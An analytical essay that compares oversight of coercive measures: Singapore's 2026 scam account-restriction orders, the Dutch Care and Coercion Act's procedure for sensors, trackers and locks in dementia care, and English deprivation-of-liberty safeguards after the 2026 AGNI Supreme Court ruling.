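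The Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) lets an officer have a bank, payment, cryptocurrency, phone or online account disabled on suspicion alone that it has a role in a scam. The account can be disabled for up to 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 more. An officer can also restrict a suspected mule's access to such services for up to three years, though Goh said that first-time mules would generally face one year. Disclosure orders let the police demand information about accounts.

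The police can order a bank to disable accounts without identifying the account holders. If they have reason to believe that accounts of a certain kind are likely to be involved in scams, they can list conditions, such as a payment to or from a particular account, and the bank must disable every account that meets them. In these cases the officer writes a rule, much as a car regulator does, and the bank's systems find the people it applies to. Those people could include a landlord who had received rent from a money mule.

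Banks can also block an account for up to 30 days on their own initiative if their suspicion is based partly on information from one of these orders. Goh explained that the bank itself may then review whether to restore the account. The customer therefore depends on the same bank that blocked the account, which is not liable for the customer's losses if it acts in good faith and with reasonable care.

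### An appeal from the police to the police

A person under a restriction order, or anyone who shares an account with them, can appeal to the Commissioner of Police. The order normally stays in force during the appeal. Under section 7, as reproduced in LawPlayer's *Appeals against restriction orders, etc*, the Commissioner can decide on documents alone, without a hearing, and can use material that the appellant did not submit. The appellant must receive the decision, but the section doesn't mention reasons. The decision is final. In common-law countries, a finality clause usually still allows judicial review, but the court would review whether the decision was lawful rather than whether the stranger was really a scammer.

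The original proposal gave the final say to the Minister for Home Affairs. Sun argued that giving it to the Commissioner avoids a conflict of interest because someone else approves the order, but that person is the Commissioner's subordinate. If the Commissioner finds that the department froze an honest person's savings, he exposes an embarrassing mistake by the police force he leads. He may well be fair, but he has a reason to hesitate that a judge would not have.

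The government's main reason for leaving the decision to the police is speed. It also says that officers who have spent time with the victim and the family are best placed to judge. These are good reasons to let the police issue the order, but not to let them decide the appeal. The money is safe while the order stays in force, so a judge could take a week to decide without helping the scammer. The officers could give evidence, so the judge could still draw on their knowledge of the case.

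In September 2026 Elysa Chen, an MP from the governing party, suggested letting people appeal the new orders against suspicious accounts through a channel outside the police, or at least setting a fixed time for a response. Goh promised details later and warned that scammers would coach mules to win their appeals. They probably would, since they already coach victims on what to tell bank staff. But scammers can also coach someone to write to the Commissioner, and a judge who questioned that person face to face might be more likely to notice the coaching than an officer reading documents.

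Singapore already involves judges in similar cases. The police can direct internet companies to block scam websites, and the 2026 law will let a computer program issue such directions. Goh told Parliament that anyone affected can ask an officer to reconsider and then go to an independent tribunal made up of a district judge or magistrate. When the police freeze an account in a criminal investigation, the owner, even if a suspect, can ask a court to release money for living expenses, whereas a scam victim under a restriction order has to ask the police. However, the police may wait up to a year before reporting a seizure to the court, twice as long as a restriction order can last.

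Sun also rejected a proposal to refer everyone under an order to an independent lawyer, saying that people were free to find their own. Because their accounts are blocked, they may need the police to release money to pay a lawyer.

Requiring a magistrate to approve every extension would take little court time at the present rate of orders. The first 14 orders would have led to at most 70 hearings, or 35 days in court at half a day each. The police could still act within hours, and the person would get a hearing before an independent judge within a month. The magistrate could also ask whether another 30 days had a real chance of changing the person's mind.

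## Monitoring devices in dementia care: the Dutch stepped procedure

The Dutch Care and Coercion Act (*Wet zorg en dwang*, or Wzd), in force since 1 January 2020, covers people with dementia, an intellectual disability or some similar conditions, such as Huntington's disease. Its principle is "no, unless", which means that care should be voluntary unless nothing else will prevent serious harm. Care professionals must consult each other about an involuntary measure, write down their reasons and review the measure at intervals. The police in Singapore can extend a restriction order five times without anyone outside the force reviewing it, whereas locking a Dutch care-home door on a woman with dementia can involve half a dozen professionals, though not necessarily a judge.

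### When a sensor counts as involuntary care

The Act, which dwangindezorg.nl's *Wet zorg en dwang psychogeriatrische en verstandelijk gehandicapte cliënten* (2022) reproduces with notes, lists nine forms of involuntary care:

- giving fluids, food, medication or other treatment
- restricting movement
- shutting a person in
- supervising them
- searching their body or clothes
- searching their room
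- checking for alcohol or drugs
- limiting how they arrange their own life, including their use of a phone
- limiting visitors

The Dutch health ministry's *Factsheet Onvrijwillige zorg* lists cameras, listening devices, motion sensors, alarm mats and GPS trackers as forms of supervision. A locked front door and a rule that a resident must always ask before going out both restrict movement.

A device becomes involuntary care when the client resists it or does not agree to it. If an expert finds that the client cannot make this particular decision, a representative, often a relative, decides instead. But the representative's consent does not cancel the client's resistance, which can begin at any time. For example, if a woman keeps pulling a tracker off her wrist, the tracker is involuntary care even if her daughter consented to it.

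Many people with dementia never resist. The ministry warns that staff may not take clients' resistance seriously, that some clients get so used to a restraint that they ask for it, and that relatives often come under pressure to agree. When a client lacks capacity, the Act therefore requires the full procedure for three measures even if nobody objects: restricting the person's movement, shutting them in, and giving medication that affects behaviour or movement and departs from professional guidelines.

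Supervision is not on that list. If a resident lacks capacity, shows no resistance and has a representative who agrees, the home can put a camera in her bedroom without starting the procedure. This is a serious gap, because the ministry's reasons apply at least as well to sensors. Hine, Nilforooshan and Barnaghi point out in *Ethical considerations in design and implementation of home-based smart care for dementia* (2022) that people tend to become less aware of passive monitoring over time. A resident who has never noticed a motion sensor can't object to it as she could to a locked door.

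Norwegian law fills this gap. Since 2013, the Patient and User Rights Act has let health and care services use alarm and tracking technology for adults who cannot consent, but only if it is necessary to prevent or limit a risk of harm to them and is in their interest. The service must consider whether the device is proportionate, whether something less intrusive would work, and whether the person would probably have agreed. Stricter rules apply if the person resists. A lifelong hiker who dreaded being shut indoors would probably have agreed to a tracker, while somebody who always hated others knowing where she was probably would not.

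The Dutch ministry considers a device's effect on the person, not just its name. A bed rail that a resident can open herself does not restrict her movement, but if she objects because it looks like a cage, it is still involuntary care. By the same reasoning, a door sensor should count as restricting movement if staff respond to every alarm by steering the resident back to bed.

### One resident and three devices

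Suppose Mrs Visser, who is 81 and has dementia, lives in a care home near a canal. Twice in one week, the night carer finds her outside at four in the morning. The home considers a sensor on the outer door that alerts the carer, a GPS tag that shows where she is, and an automatic lock that keeps the door shut at night. An expert has found that she cannot weigh the risks of going out at night, so her daughter represents her in that decision.

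| Device | What it does | Procedure required if she does not resist and her daughter agrees? | Doctor must agree if the procedure applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door sensor | Alerts a carer when she leaves | No | No |
| GPS tag | Shows where she has gone | No | No |
| Automatic lock | Keeps her inside | Yes | Yes |

On the first night, the home may have to act before anyone can meet. If Mrs Visser's care plan could not have provided for the situation, the professional in charge of her care (the care coordinator) can order an involuntary measure at once. The coordinator must record the decision within 48 hours, and the measure can last no more than two weeks. The home must tell Mrs Visser and her daughter, beforehand if possible, unless doing so would clearly cause Mrs Visser serious harm.

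The team then has to look for voluntary alternatives. The coordinator meets at least one expert from another discipline, such as a psychologist, to discuss the danger, what might cause the behaviour, how the people and surroundings affect it, and what could prevent it without coercion. Mrs Visser and her daughter may attend. The daughter might explain that her mother ran a bakery for forty years and always got up at four. Breakfast at four and a walk round the garden with the carer may then be all Mrs Visser needs. The door sensor can be part of the voluntary plan if she accepts the sensor.

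The GPS tag fails at this stage if the resident takes it off every evening. Hiding it in her shoe would only stop her from showing an objection that the staff already know about, so the home should still treat the tag as involuntary care.

If she still heads for the canal, the team can consider coercion. Coercion is allowed only if her behaviour leads to serious harm because of her dementia, and the measure is necessary, suitable, proportionate and the least intrusive one that would prevent the harm. "Serious harm" covers actual harm and a considerable risk of it, and includes financial damage and annoying behaviour that provokes other people to aggression. The Act sets no probability for a "considerable" risk, so two teams could reach different decisions on the same facts.

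The distances matter more than the technology. Mrs Visser walks at 3 kilometres an hour, or 50 metres a minute, so she would reach a canal 100 metres away in two minutes. If the night carer needs five minutes to get to the door, neither the sensor nor the tag will keep Mrs Visser out of the water. A fence along the bank might, without restricting anyone's movement, so the team should choose the lock only if a fence won't work.

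If the coordinator is not a doctor, a doctor involved in her care must also consent to any restriction of movement, including a lock. The coordinator then writes down the harm the lock is meant to prevent, who may use it, for how long, and how the home will phase it out.

The plan goes next to the Wzd officer, a doctor, psychologist or specialist in behavioural support appointed by the care provider. The officer checks whether the plan avoids involuntary care as far as possible and is suited to preventing serious harm. If it falls short, the coordinator must change it as the officer directs. The provider may employ the officer but may not tell the officer how to decide, and it must consult the clients' council before making the appointment. These rules give the officer more independence than reviewers at a bank or chatbot company usually have, although the officer may still hesitate to upset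 colleagues.

### Can a lock be automatic?

Even after the plan is approved, Article 13 allows a carer to use an involuntary measure, such as locking the door on a given night, only after establishing that the harm described in the plan is actually occurring and that nothing less intrusive would prevent it in the circumstances. According to the notes to the Act, involuntary care should not become automatic just because it is in the plan, but carers need not repeat the team's whole assessment.

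A lock on a timer is hard to reconcile with this rule. It shuts at eleven every evening, whether Mrs Visser is walking towards the door or asleep, without anyone checking her situation first. The home could instead fit a sensor that alerts the carer, who then decides whether to lock the door and can do so from a phone.

A sensor that triggered the lock by itself would also lock the door by mistake too often. Suppose the sensor is on her bedroom door, and she gets up three times a night to use the toilet and tries to leave the building four times a month. Of about 94 alarms in a 30-day month, only four would be for attempts to leave. The 90 false alarms would do her little harm if a carer only glanced down the corridor each time, but the same signal should not lock a door. Moving the sensor to the outer door would remove most of the false alarms, but the warning would come later.

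### How long it can last

A more flexible version of the procedure, agreed between the government and the care sector, took effect in January 2024. Under this version, according to a dwangindezorg.nl leaflet, the coordinator, the client and the representative agree on how long the measure will last and when to review it. It cannot run for more than six months without a review. If they cannot agree, or the plan gives no period, the review takes place after three months. The client, the representative or a care professional can ask for an earlier review.

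Mrs Visser objects to the lock, so she should get a review after three months, while a resident who doesn't object to the same lock may wait six. If people who never object most need protection, they should get the earlier review.

Every review must include an expert who is not involved in the client's care. If the home has already extended the measure once and still can't phase it out, the coordinator should preferably ask an independent expert for advice, but may use another uninvolved expert if that is impossible. In either case, the expert can come from within the organisation, because Parliament dropped the requirement for an external one to reduce the administrative burden. A colleague from another team can provide the "fresh look" at a review.

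Providers can keep using the 2020 steps instead of the 2024 version. The 2020 steps limit the first period to three months, and require an uninvolved expert for the second and an independent expert's advice after that. The home can extend the measure by up to three months while it waits for the advice. Later periods can last six months if the measure follows the advice, but only three if it does not. The advice is not binding, but the longer period gives the coordinator a reason to follow it. If every period runs to its maximum, the 2020 steps require three new decisions in the first nine months, compared with one under the 2024 version if everyone agrees on six months.

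Neither version limits the number of extensions. A limit like Singapore's 180 days would make little sense here, because dementia gets worse and the canal will still be dangerous after that time. Without a limit, though, routine reviews could keep the door locked for the rest of Mrs Visser's life. Reviewers should check each time whether she has recently tried to leave and what happened when staff left the door unlocked under supervision. If staff never try this, the lock will seem to be working even if she no longer needs it.

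### Complaining about the lock

Mrs Visser and her daughter can get free help from a client adviser (*cliëntenvertrouwenspersoon*), who takes the client's side. Stemgever's *Consultatiereactie* (2025) explains that the four organisations that supply these advisers are independent of care providers and are funded by the health ministry. This is better than Singapore's arrangement, which leaves people to find their own lawyer.

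Either of them can take a complaint to a complaints committee, which normally has 14 days to decide and can suspend the measure in the meantime. If they disagree with the result, or the committee takes too long, they can go to court. The care provider can also ask the court to reconsider the committee's decision. A court can therefore make the final decision on a lock that was used without court approval. Admitting someone to a home against their will falls under other rules and requires a court's authorisation.

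Getting a complaint started is difficult. Mrs Visser may be furious at the locked door at four in the morning and remember nothing when the adviser calls after lunch. Her daughter sleeps better because of the lock, so she is unlikely to complain for her mother. An adviser who regularly walks round the ward, reads the night reports and asks about locked doors would find more problems than one who waits for a complaint.

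### More awareness and more paperwork

The official evaluation came in two parts. The first, *Eerste evaluatie Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg en Wet zorg en dwang* (Legemaate, Nuijen, Voskes and colleagues, 2021), covered the Wzd together with the new law on compulsory psychiatric care. People working with the two laws reported a sharp rise in paperwork, and many could not see its purpose. The researchers could not tell whether coercion had fallen. They postponed the figures on its use to the second part because the pandemic had delayed both the introduction of the laws and the data.

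Complaints seemed to be about as frequent as under the previous law. The researchers concluded that neither law had created problems serious enough to make clients complain more often. This evidence is weak in dementia care because it depends on complaints from people who may not understand the measure, remember it or know that they can complain.

The second part, published in October 2022, concluded that the laws had not yet achieved enough of what they were meant to do. The government summarises it in *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, its explanatory memorandum to a reform bill. The researchers thought the steps had made carers more aware of unnecessary coercion, but they found the procedure too rigid and warned that it could become a ritual for justifying decisions staff had already made.

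The memorandum also cites a 2022 survey by the consultancy PwC. Of the respondents, 87% said that the Wzd had contributed to awareness, 83% that it had increased the administrative burden, and 78% that it had made care more complex to organise. These are opinions, so they do not show whether fewer residents now live behind locked doors.

The government put the reform bill out for public consultation on 21 March 2025. It would write much of the 2024 version into the Act, including the six-month maximum. A client who disagrees with the coordinator about which uninvolved expert to consult could bring in their own, and providers would have to mention the client adviser as soon as they consider coercion. The bill would keep the extra protection for people who do not resist, but only for the same three measures, so it would still not cover cameras and trackers.

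The government's main argument is that procedures take up time staff could spend listening to clients. That is plausible, but longer intervals between reviews can also prolong needless confinement. If a lock becomes unnecessary at a random point between two reviews, and nobody asks for an early one, it stays in use for half the interval on average, which is six weeks with reviews every three months and three months with reviews every six. The reform is worthwhile only if staff use the time they save to find alternatives, and nobody can check that without figures on how often homes use each measure. Providers already have to send the health inspectorate data on involuntary care every six months.

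### Less pressure for a tracker than for a meal?

Some ethicists think carers should be slower to impose a device than to insist on ordinary care. *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* (Nordgren, 2017) ranks eight ways of responding when someone with dementia says no, from explaining things in terms the person understands, through persuasion, nudges and rewards, to deception and coercion. The starting point is always to accept the refusal. Pressure can become justified for food, medication or washing because these are essential to survival, health or hygiene, whereas devices are usually only useful extras.

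Nordgren adds that pressing a person to accept a device is especially hard to defend if they have to pay for it themselves, or if its real purpose is to reduce carers' visits. For some people with dementia, those visits are the only company they have.

He allows exceptions. A fall detector can be essential for someone who falls often and can no longer press an alarm button, and in some such cases he thinks even deception or coercion might be justified. He doubts this is ever true of a GPS tag hidden in clothes or shoes, because a carer or relative could go for a walk with the person instead. He is also wary of systems that raise an alarm when someone leaves a set area, since a man might not want his family to know he has gone to the pub.

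One defence of monitoring devices is that they may replace something worse. Hine and colleagues discuss whether home monitoring, although it intrudes on privacy, could protect autonomy by delaying a move into residential care. In a care home, a sensor might similarly allow staff to leave a door unlocked. If a resident refused the sensor, staff would keep the door locked, which she would probably like even less.

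Both arguments depend on what would happen without the device. Nordgren's alternative to the hidden tag is a companion, and walking with Mrs Visser for half an hour every night would take a carer about 180 hours a year. A home with two carers on duty at night might manage that, but a home with one cannot, because the other residents would be alone. The least intrusive option therefore depends partly on the staffing budget, and a provider could make coercion look necessary by employing too few people. The Act requires providers to offer enough voluntary care to avoid this, but a Wzd officer who reviews one plan at a time would struggle to enforce this requirement.

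The reply also holds only if the device replaces the lock. A home that installs a sensor but keeps the door locked has restricted the resident twice. The care plan should therefore state which restriction will end when the device is installed, and on what date.

### Deciding for a whole ward

A lock on a shared door also confines Mrs Visser's neighbours. Each neighbour who cannot use the code to open it needs a separate decision, and the home cannot avoid this by calling the locked door a house rule. The Ministerie van VWS accepts house rules only if they apply to everybody and go no further than order and safety require for the whole group, and it does not allow homes to use them to disguise involuntary care. For example, an ordinary home for people with disabilities may not adopt a rule that staff search every bedroom once a fortnight.

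English psychiatric hospitals have had a dispute over this kind of decision. The Oxevision system uses an infrared-sensitive camera in the patient's bedroom to let staff check pulse and breathing without going in, so nurses need not wake patients several times a night to check that they are alive. Patients objected that the provider had decided for the whole ward, and that they were therefore observed because of the room they were given rather than any risk they posed.

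The objection is good even if the cameras save lives. A patient at high risk of suicide and a patient due to go home on Friday have very different reasons to accept a camera, and a decision for the whole ward ignores the difference. Such a decision can also be especially distressing for someone whose illness involves a fear of being watched. Deciding for each patient would take more time but would not require removing any cameras. Staff could leave each camera off until they had a reason to use it, and cover the lens so that the patient knew it was off.

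### Small steps that nobody decides on

A home or family can also end up with constant surveillance without choosing it. *Between the Algorithm's Recommendation and the Individual's Will* (Łaszewska-Hellrigel, 2026) describes a model case based on common patterns in home care. A woman with early cognitive impairment lives alone and wants to stay there. After two minor episodes of confusion, she agrees to a door sensor, medication reminders and an alert if she doesn't move for an unusually long time. Over the following months, the provider adds software that classifies her activity as normal or abnormal, then alerts for wandering at night, then spoken prompts. Finally, her daughter asks for a camera in the hallway. The woman says she feels watched, and is told that the changes are necessary because her risk profile has worsened.

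Each change is easy to defend, and none is an obvious point to stop. If the woman came under the Act, the Dutch procedure would help once she complained about feeling watched, because that complaint is resistance. It would do little before then, because she may not notice new software for a sensor that is already on the wall, and she can't resist a change that nobody has mentioned.

Łaszewska-Hellrigel argues that agreement to a simple alarm does not cover a system that does something different, and that providers should ask for consent again whenever monitoring becomes more intrusive. They should also keep emergency alarms separate from the monitoring of daily habits, and record why a milder option is not enough. Someone has to define what counts as more intrusive. A workable rule would require a new decision whenever a system collects a new kind of information, sends it to a new person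 or triggers a new response. The night alerts, the spoken prompts and the camera would each require a new decision under this rule.

Asking for consent again is less reliable in dementia care, because the person's capacity usually declines as the monitoring grows. By the time a camera is proposed, the mother may no longer be able to decide about it, and the daughter who wants it could be the one who consents for her. An uninvolved expert should take part in that decision even if the mother says nothing. The expert should compare the whole system with what the mother first agreed to, since a comparison with last month's settings will always show only a small change.

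It would be better still to ask her at the start, while she can decide, which later steps she would accept. She might agree to a GPS tag if she begins to get lost, but never to a camera. If she puts these wishes in writing, the Wzd requires the coordinator to attach them to the care plan and explain in writing any decision not to follow them.

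## Confinement in care homes: council authorisation and the right to go to court

Dutch care staff can lock a resident in without asking a court, which hears the case only if somebody complains. In England and Wales, a care home needs permission from an outside body only if its arrangements deprive a resident of liberty, meaning that the resident is confined without valid consent and the state is responsible for the confinement. In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court narrowed that definition, so many residents may now lose this outside check even though their doors are still locked.

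### A man who never tried to leave

In July 1997 an autistic man known as HL became agitated and started harming himself, and doctors admitted him to Bournewood, a secure psychiatric hospital. He had a profound mental disability and could neither agree to treatment nor refuse it. The doctors did not detain him under the Mental Health Act, because he never tried to leave. But they sedated him regularly and kept his usual carers away, and they would have detained him at once if he had shown signs of wanting to go. A relative went to court on his behalf that September, and he returned to his carers in December. The House of Lords eventually ruled that necessity made the hospital's actions lawful.

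The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in *HL v United Kingdom* (2004), which Sales and Simler (2026) describe in detail in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to detain people "of unsound mind", but only under a procedure laid down by law. Anyone detained must also be able to get a speedy court decision on whether the detention is lawful. No legal procedure governed HL's admission, and the English courts could not examine whether he needed to be in hospital.

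### The care home applies and the council decides

Parliament responded with the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, which have applied to adults in hospitals and care homes since April 2009. They work as follows:

1. The care home applies to the local council. If the matter is urgent, the home can authorise the confinement itself for seven days, with a possible extension of seven more.
2. Assessors from outside the home examine the resident. They check her age, her mental health, whether she has capacity to decide about staying there, and whether confinement is in her best interests. They also check that the scheme covers her case and that nobody with legal power to refuse for her has done so.
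3. If she meets all the requirements, the council can authorise the confinement for up to a year and attach conditions.
4. The council appoints a representative for her, often a relative or friend. In some cases she also gets an independent advocate.
5. She or her representative can ask the council for a review or challenge the authorisation in the Court of Protection, which can change it or end it.

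Only the Court of Protection can authorise a deprivation of liberty for people who live elsewhere, such as in their own home or in supported living (rented housing with care staff).

The council is more independent than a care home reviewing its own locks, but it often arranges and pays for the placement it is judging, whereas a court has no such stake. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Unlawful deprivation of liberty and the retrospective effect of AGNI* (2026) describes a case in which a court declared a woman's authorisation invalid from the date on which she had capacity to decide where to live. But going to court can be very slow. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Considering 'deprivation of liberty' in a family home setting after AGNI* (2026) describes a case that a council brought in April 2024 about a woman with round-the-clock care and cameras. Her final hearing took place in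 June 2026, after one judge had withdrawn and another had died.

*Polly and AGNI* (Kitzinger, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 1% of people under the Safeguards ever have a court case. Most of them therefore depend on the assessor's visit. Kitzinger's sister Polly has needed constant care since a car crash in 2009. Assessors recommended that staff take her out more, and the council sometimes made this a condition. Two carers had refused to fasten the lap belt that stops her sliding out of her wheelchair, because they thought it would deprive her of her liberty. Assessors reassured staff that they could fasten it.

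Another sister, Tess, is Polly's representative and feels the role gives her some standing with the staff. The family needs it, because an earlier home evicted Polly after they complained. But Kitzinger also describes periods when Polly had no authorisation, and assessments that repeated inaccurate information about her.

### The acid test

The Safeguards defined a deprivation of liberty only by reference to Article 5. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the Supreme Court had to decide whether three people whose care was kind and fairly ordinary were deprived of their liberty. MIG, a young woman with a learning disability, lived with a foster mother she called "Mummy" and had never tried to leave. Her sister MEG lived in a small residential home, took tranquillisers for anxiety and sometimes needed physical restraint. P, a man with Down's syndrome and cerebral palsy, lived in a staffed bungalow and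 went to a day centre five days a week.

The court held that all three were deprived of their liberty, unanimously for P and by four votes to three for the sisters. Baroness Hale, who gave the leading judgment, set out what she called an acid test. A person is confined if carers constantly supervise and control them and would not let them leave, even if they are happy, the place is homely and the purpose is to care for them. "A gilded cage is still a cage," she wrote. She thought that people so vulnerable needed a regular independent check, so courts should err on the side of caution when deciding who is confined.

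The test was easy to apply and covered a very large number of people. Before the Safeguards began, the government had expected 21,000 applications in the first year, falling later to about 5,000 a year. Applications numbered 13,700 in the year before *Cheshire West*. In the year to March 2025, councils in England alone received 364,900, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England, 2024 to 2025* (2026). The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, estimated in 2017 that full compliance would cost £2.2 billion a year, about 2% of NHS England's budget.

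### Four months in the queue

English councils completed 353,935 applications in 2024 to 2025 and took 126 days on average. The legal limit for a standard application is 21 days, and councils met it in 21.1% of those cases. At the end of the year, 118,850 applications were still waiting, which would take about four months to clear at that year's pace if no new ones arrived. About 1,000 arrive every day, so an average wait of 21 days would require a queue of no more than about 21,000.

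Residents remain confined while the council considers the application. An urgent authorisation lasts at most 14 days, so a resident who waits the average time spends another 112 days confined without legal authority. During that time she generally has no representative, and there is no authorisation for her to challenge. Under the Safeguards, confinement continues if the council does nothing, whereas a restriction order in Singapore ends if nobody renews it. The council's deadline is therefore of little use to the resident, because missing it does not free her.

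In 2024 to 2025, councils closed 178,140 applications without assessing the resident, half of all those they completed. The Law Commission found in 2017 that in many cases the resident died, moved or left hospital before an assessment began, which probably explains much of the total. If a resident with dementia dies in her third month in the home, before an assessment, she has been confined until her death without anyone from outside checking whether she needed to be.

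Councils refused only 2.5% of the applications they fully assessed, but an assessor can approve a confinement and still bring about improvements, such as Polly's extra outings. The low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that the assessments are a formality. A four-month delay postpones those improvements too.

Parliament passed a simpler replacement, the Liberty Protection Safeguards, in 2019. No government has brought it into force.

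### Why the Supreme Court abandoned its own test

The 2026 case began in Northern Ireland, where the health minister wanted to revise the official guidance on confinement. Under the proposed version, someone without legal capacity could count as consenting if they showed positive feelings about their care. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the Supreme Court whether this was compatible with Article 5. Lawyers call the case AGNI, after her office. The British government also argued that the acid test itself was wrong.

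On 2 June 2026 the seven judges, including Lord Hodge, who had dissented in 2014, unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. Their main reason was that the legislation gives "deprivation of liberty" the same meaning as in Article 5, and the European Court had never adopted an acid test. That court starts from the person's actual situation and weighs the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how staff carry them out. It also considers how close the case is to the standard example of a prisoner in a cell. Continuous supervision and not being free to leave still matter, but they are no longer enough to establish a deprivation of liberty.

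| Feature of the case | *Cheshire West* (2014) | Supreme Court (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The person does not object | Irrelevant | Points away from deprivation if they are able to object |
| The purpose is care or protection | Irrelevant | Relevant, but not decisive |
| The setting is an ordinary home | Irrelevant | Restrictions usually have to be more severe to count |
| The person lacks legal capacity | Treated as unable to consent | May still consent by showing contentment |
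| The person is too disabled to form a wish to leave | Can still be a deprivation | Not a deprivation |

Sales and Simler, who wrote the judgment, thought that Baroness Hale had reasoned backwards by stretching the meaning of detention because vulnerable people may need regular checks. In their view, other laws can provide those checks. They also pointed out that public authorities cannot appeal to the European Court, so if British judges read Article 5 too broadly, only British judges can correct it.

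The change on consent is the most radical. A person gives valid consent under Article 5 if they are aware of their surroundings, have a basic understanding of how they live, and show that they accept it. They do not have to understand and weigh the alternatives, as they would under the Mental Capacity Act. The judges relied on a Latvian case in which a man had fought to leave one care home but later refused to move from another because he was satisfied there. The European Court held that he had tacitly agreed to stay in the second home. Nobody may infer consent if there is serious doubt about what the person feels.

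The judges then looked again at the three people in *Cheshire West* and concluded that neither MIG nor MEG had been deprived of her liberty. They doubted that P had been. Relying on findings by the trial judge, who had never met MEG, they accepted that she was happy in her residential home and found no sign that the tranquillisers had stopped her from forming a view.

A resident's contentment is a good reason to leave her where she is, but a weaker reason to stop checking on her, because she may seem content when she is drugged, afraid of the staff or unaware that she could live elsewhere. The draft Northern Irish guidance addresses some of this by requiring evidence of a positive attitude, such as being keen to get back after a day out, and says that a lack of objection is not enough. Staff must be able to explain at any time why they believe the person consents, and officials told the court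 that there would be a formal review at least once a year. The draft also does not let people consent to a deprivation of liberty in advance, before they lose capacity.

### Two supported-living placements, two results

Judges have already reached different conclusions about similar arrangements. In *Oxfordshire County Council v P* (2026), Owens gave the first reported judgment under the new approach in July 2026 and found that a woman in supported living was deprived of her liberty. The judge also considered what would happen if the woman moved in with G, another party to the case. *The First Reported Judgment After the Supreme Court's Decision in AGNI*, by Reeds, the law firm that acted for G, explains that she would not be free to leave that house either and would be closely supervised. The judge thought this would probably be confinement, but that whether it deprived her of her liberty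 would largely depend on how she reacted to living there.

Six weeks later, Burrows (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)*, which concerned a 25-year-old man with autism and a learning disability. AR also lives in supported living. The outside doors and garden gate are locked, the windows open only a little, and there are cameras in the communal areas. One member of staff is with him at all times, and two when he goes out. Staff sometimes physically redirect him.

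AR does not speak, and nobody can be sure what he wants. He has tried to open the garden gate and climb onto the roof, sometimes while calm, and has refused to unpack the suitcase he brought from his parents' house. But he enjoys swimming and adventure golf, and his sleep and diet have improved. Burrows found that AR could not give valid consent. Even so, the judge held that he was not confined, because the restrictions were meant to protect him, the placement was fairly normal, and he would need close supervision wherever he lived.

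The last of these reasons is the least convincing. It shows that AR needs the locks, but AR is locked in whether or not they are needed. It also means that people with more severe disabilities get less protection, because more restriction counts as normal for them. Burrows acknowledged that this concern had influenced the Supreme Court in 2014.

The facts may explain why the two cases ended differently, but a care-home manager would struggle to predict either result. The charities Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society had warned the Supreme Court about this unpredictability, arguing that the acid test was at least clear enough for care staff to use.

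Later cases suggest that a clear objection makes the most difference. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the 'necessary element' of coercion* (2026), a post on a specialist legal blog, quotes a judge who arranged the recent cases along a spectrum, from MIG, who was happy with her foster mother, to a man who objected to a secure placement far from his family and a teenager who strongly objected to a secure unit.

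The case before that judge also showed how easily an assessor can get this wrong. A very experienced council assessor had concluded that a care-home resident called TW was not deprived of her liberty, but had been unable to meet her. TW had repeatedly objected to living in the home. After the council's own social worker gave evidence, the council stopped relying on the assessment and took a neutral position.

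### Valerie stops asking to go home

Wildbore, in *AGNI*, describes a case from the advice line that the charity Care Rights UK runs for older people in care. Valerie (not her real name) went into a care home for a short stay and then found she had become a permanent resident. She objected and wanted to go home. The home put her on anti-anxiety medication, which her family say left her dulled and withdrawn, and she stopped asking to go home. An assessment later found that she did not need an authorisation because she was consenting. The family felt that nobody had considered what the medication had done to her.

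If the family's account is right, this was a misuse of the ruling. The Supreme Court warned that compliance may mean little in someone whose medication can suppress objections. The government's guidance of 15 June, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (DHSC, 2026), tells assessors to consider earlier objections and watch for sedation, and tells care homes to refer doubtful cases to the council.

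A judge drew much the same line in a later hospital case. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026) describes a plan to sedate a 17-year-old with a severe learning disability before a caesarean section. The judge distinguished sedation to keep her calm in a strange place from sedation to overcome a strong objection to the operation, which might well deprive her of her liberty. Valerie's medication, as her family describes it, looks much more like the second.

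But a correct rule does not help Valerie unless someone applies it to her. The home decides whether to refer her, and the home's own medication may be making her look content. HL was in the same position in 1997, sedated and quiet in a hospital that saw no need for a formal procedure. His case would still count as a deprivation of liberty under the new approach, but someone outside the hospital would first have to hear about it.

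In the International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people*, Oliver Lewis, the barrister who represented the charities, gives other reasons why a resident might seem to agree when they don't. Staff may misread people who don't speak, and residents who depend on their carers may be afraid to say what they want.

The case for the ruling is also strong. Assessments can be intrusive and upsetting. Strangers read about the resident's diagnosis, medication and family quarrels, and decide whether the place she calls home is right for her. In 2018 a parliamentary committee heard from families who were distressed to learn that a happy relative counted as detained in law. It thought this was hard to reconcile with the UN disability convention's emphasis on people's own wishes. Assessing her also leaves professionals less time for a resident who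 tries to leave every night.

That saving could be large. Councils fully assessed 159,665 applications in 2024 to 2025. If the number of applications fell by 56%, the same staff could fully assess all the rest. Homes would make about 205,000 fewer applications a year, and if they had misjudged the resident in one of every 20 of those cases, about 10,000 would concern people like Valerie. The one in 20 is a guess, and the old system also failed to assess a great many people. But it failed because it was short of staff, and more money could have reduced those failures. Under the new approach, no application is made for a resident whom the home wrongly considers content.

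A short visit would be a reasonable compromise. Somebody from outside would meet each resident the home considers content, look at her medication records and speak to a relative. At half a day each, 205,000 visits would need about 500 full-time staff, or three or four per council. Baroness Hale wrote in 2014 that the checks need not be as elaborate as the existing ones.

### What protects a resident without an authorisation

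Article 8 of the Convention still protects the private and family life of residents outside the Safeguards. Staff must still follow the Mental Capacity Act's rules on best interests and restraint. Councils should review care plans at least once a year, and must investigate if they suspect abuse or neglect. The Court of Protection can still decide disputes about where a person should live or whom they may see.

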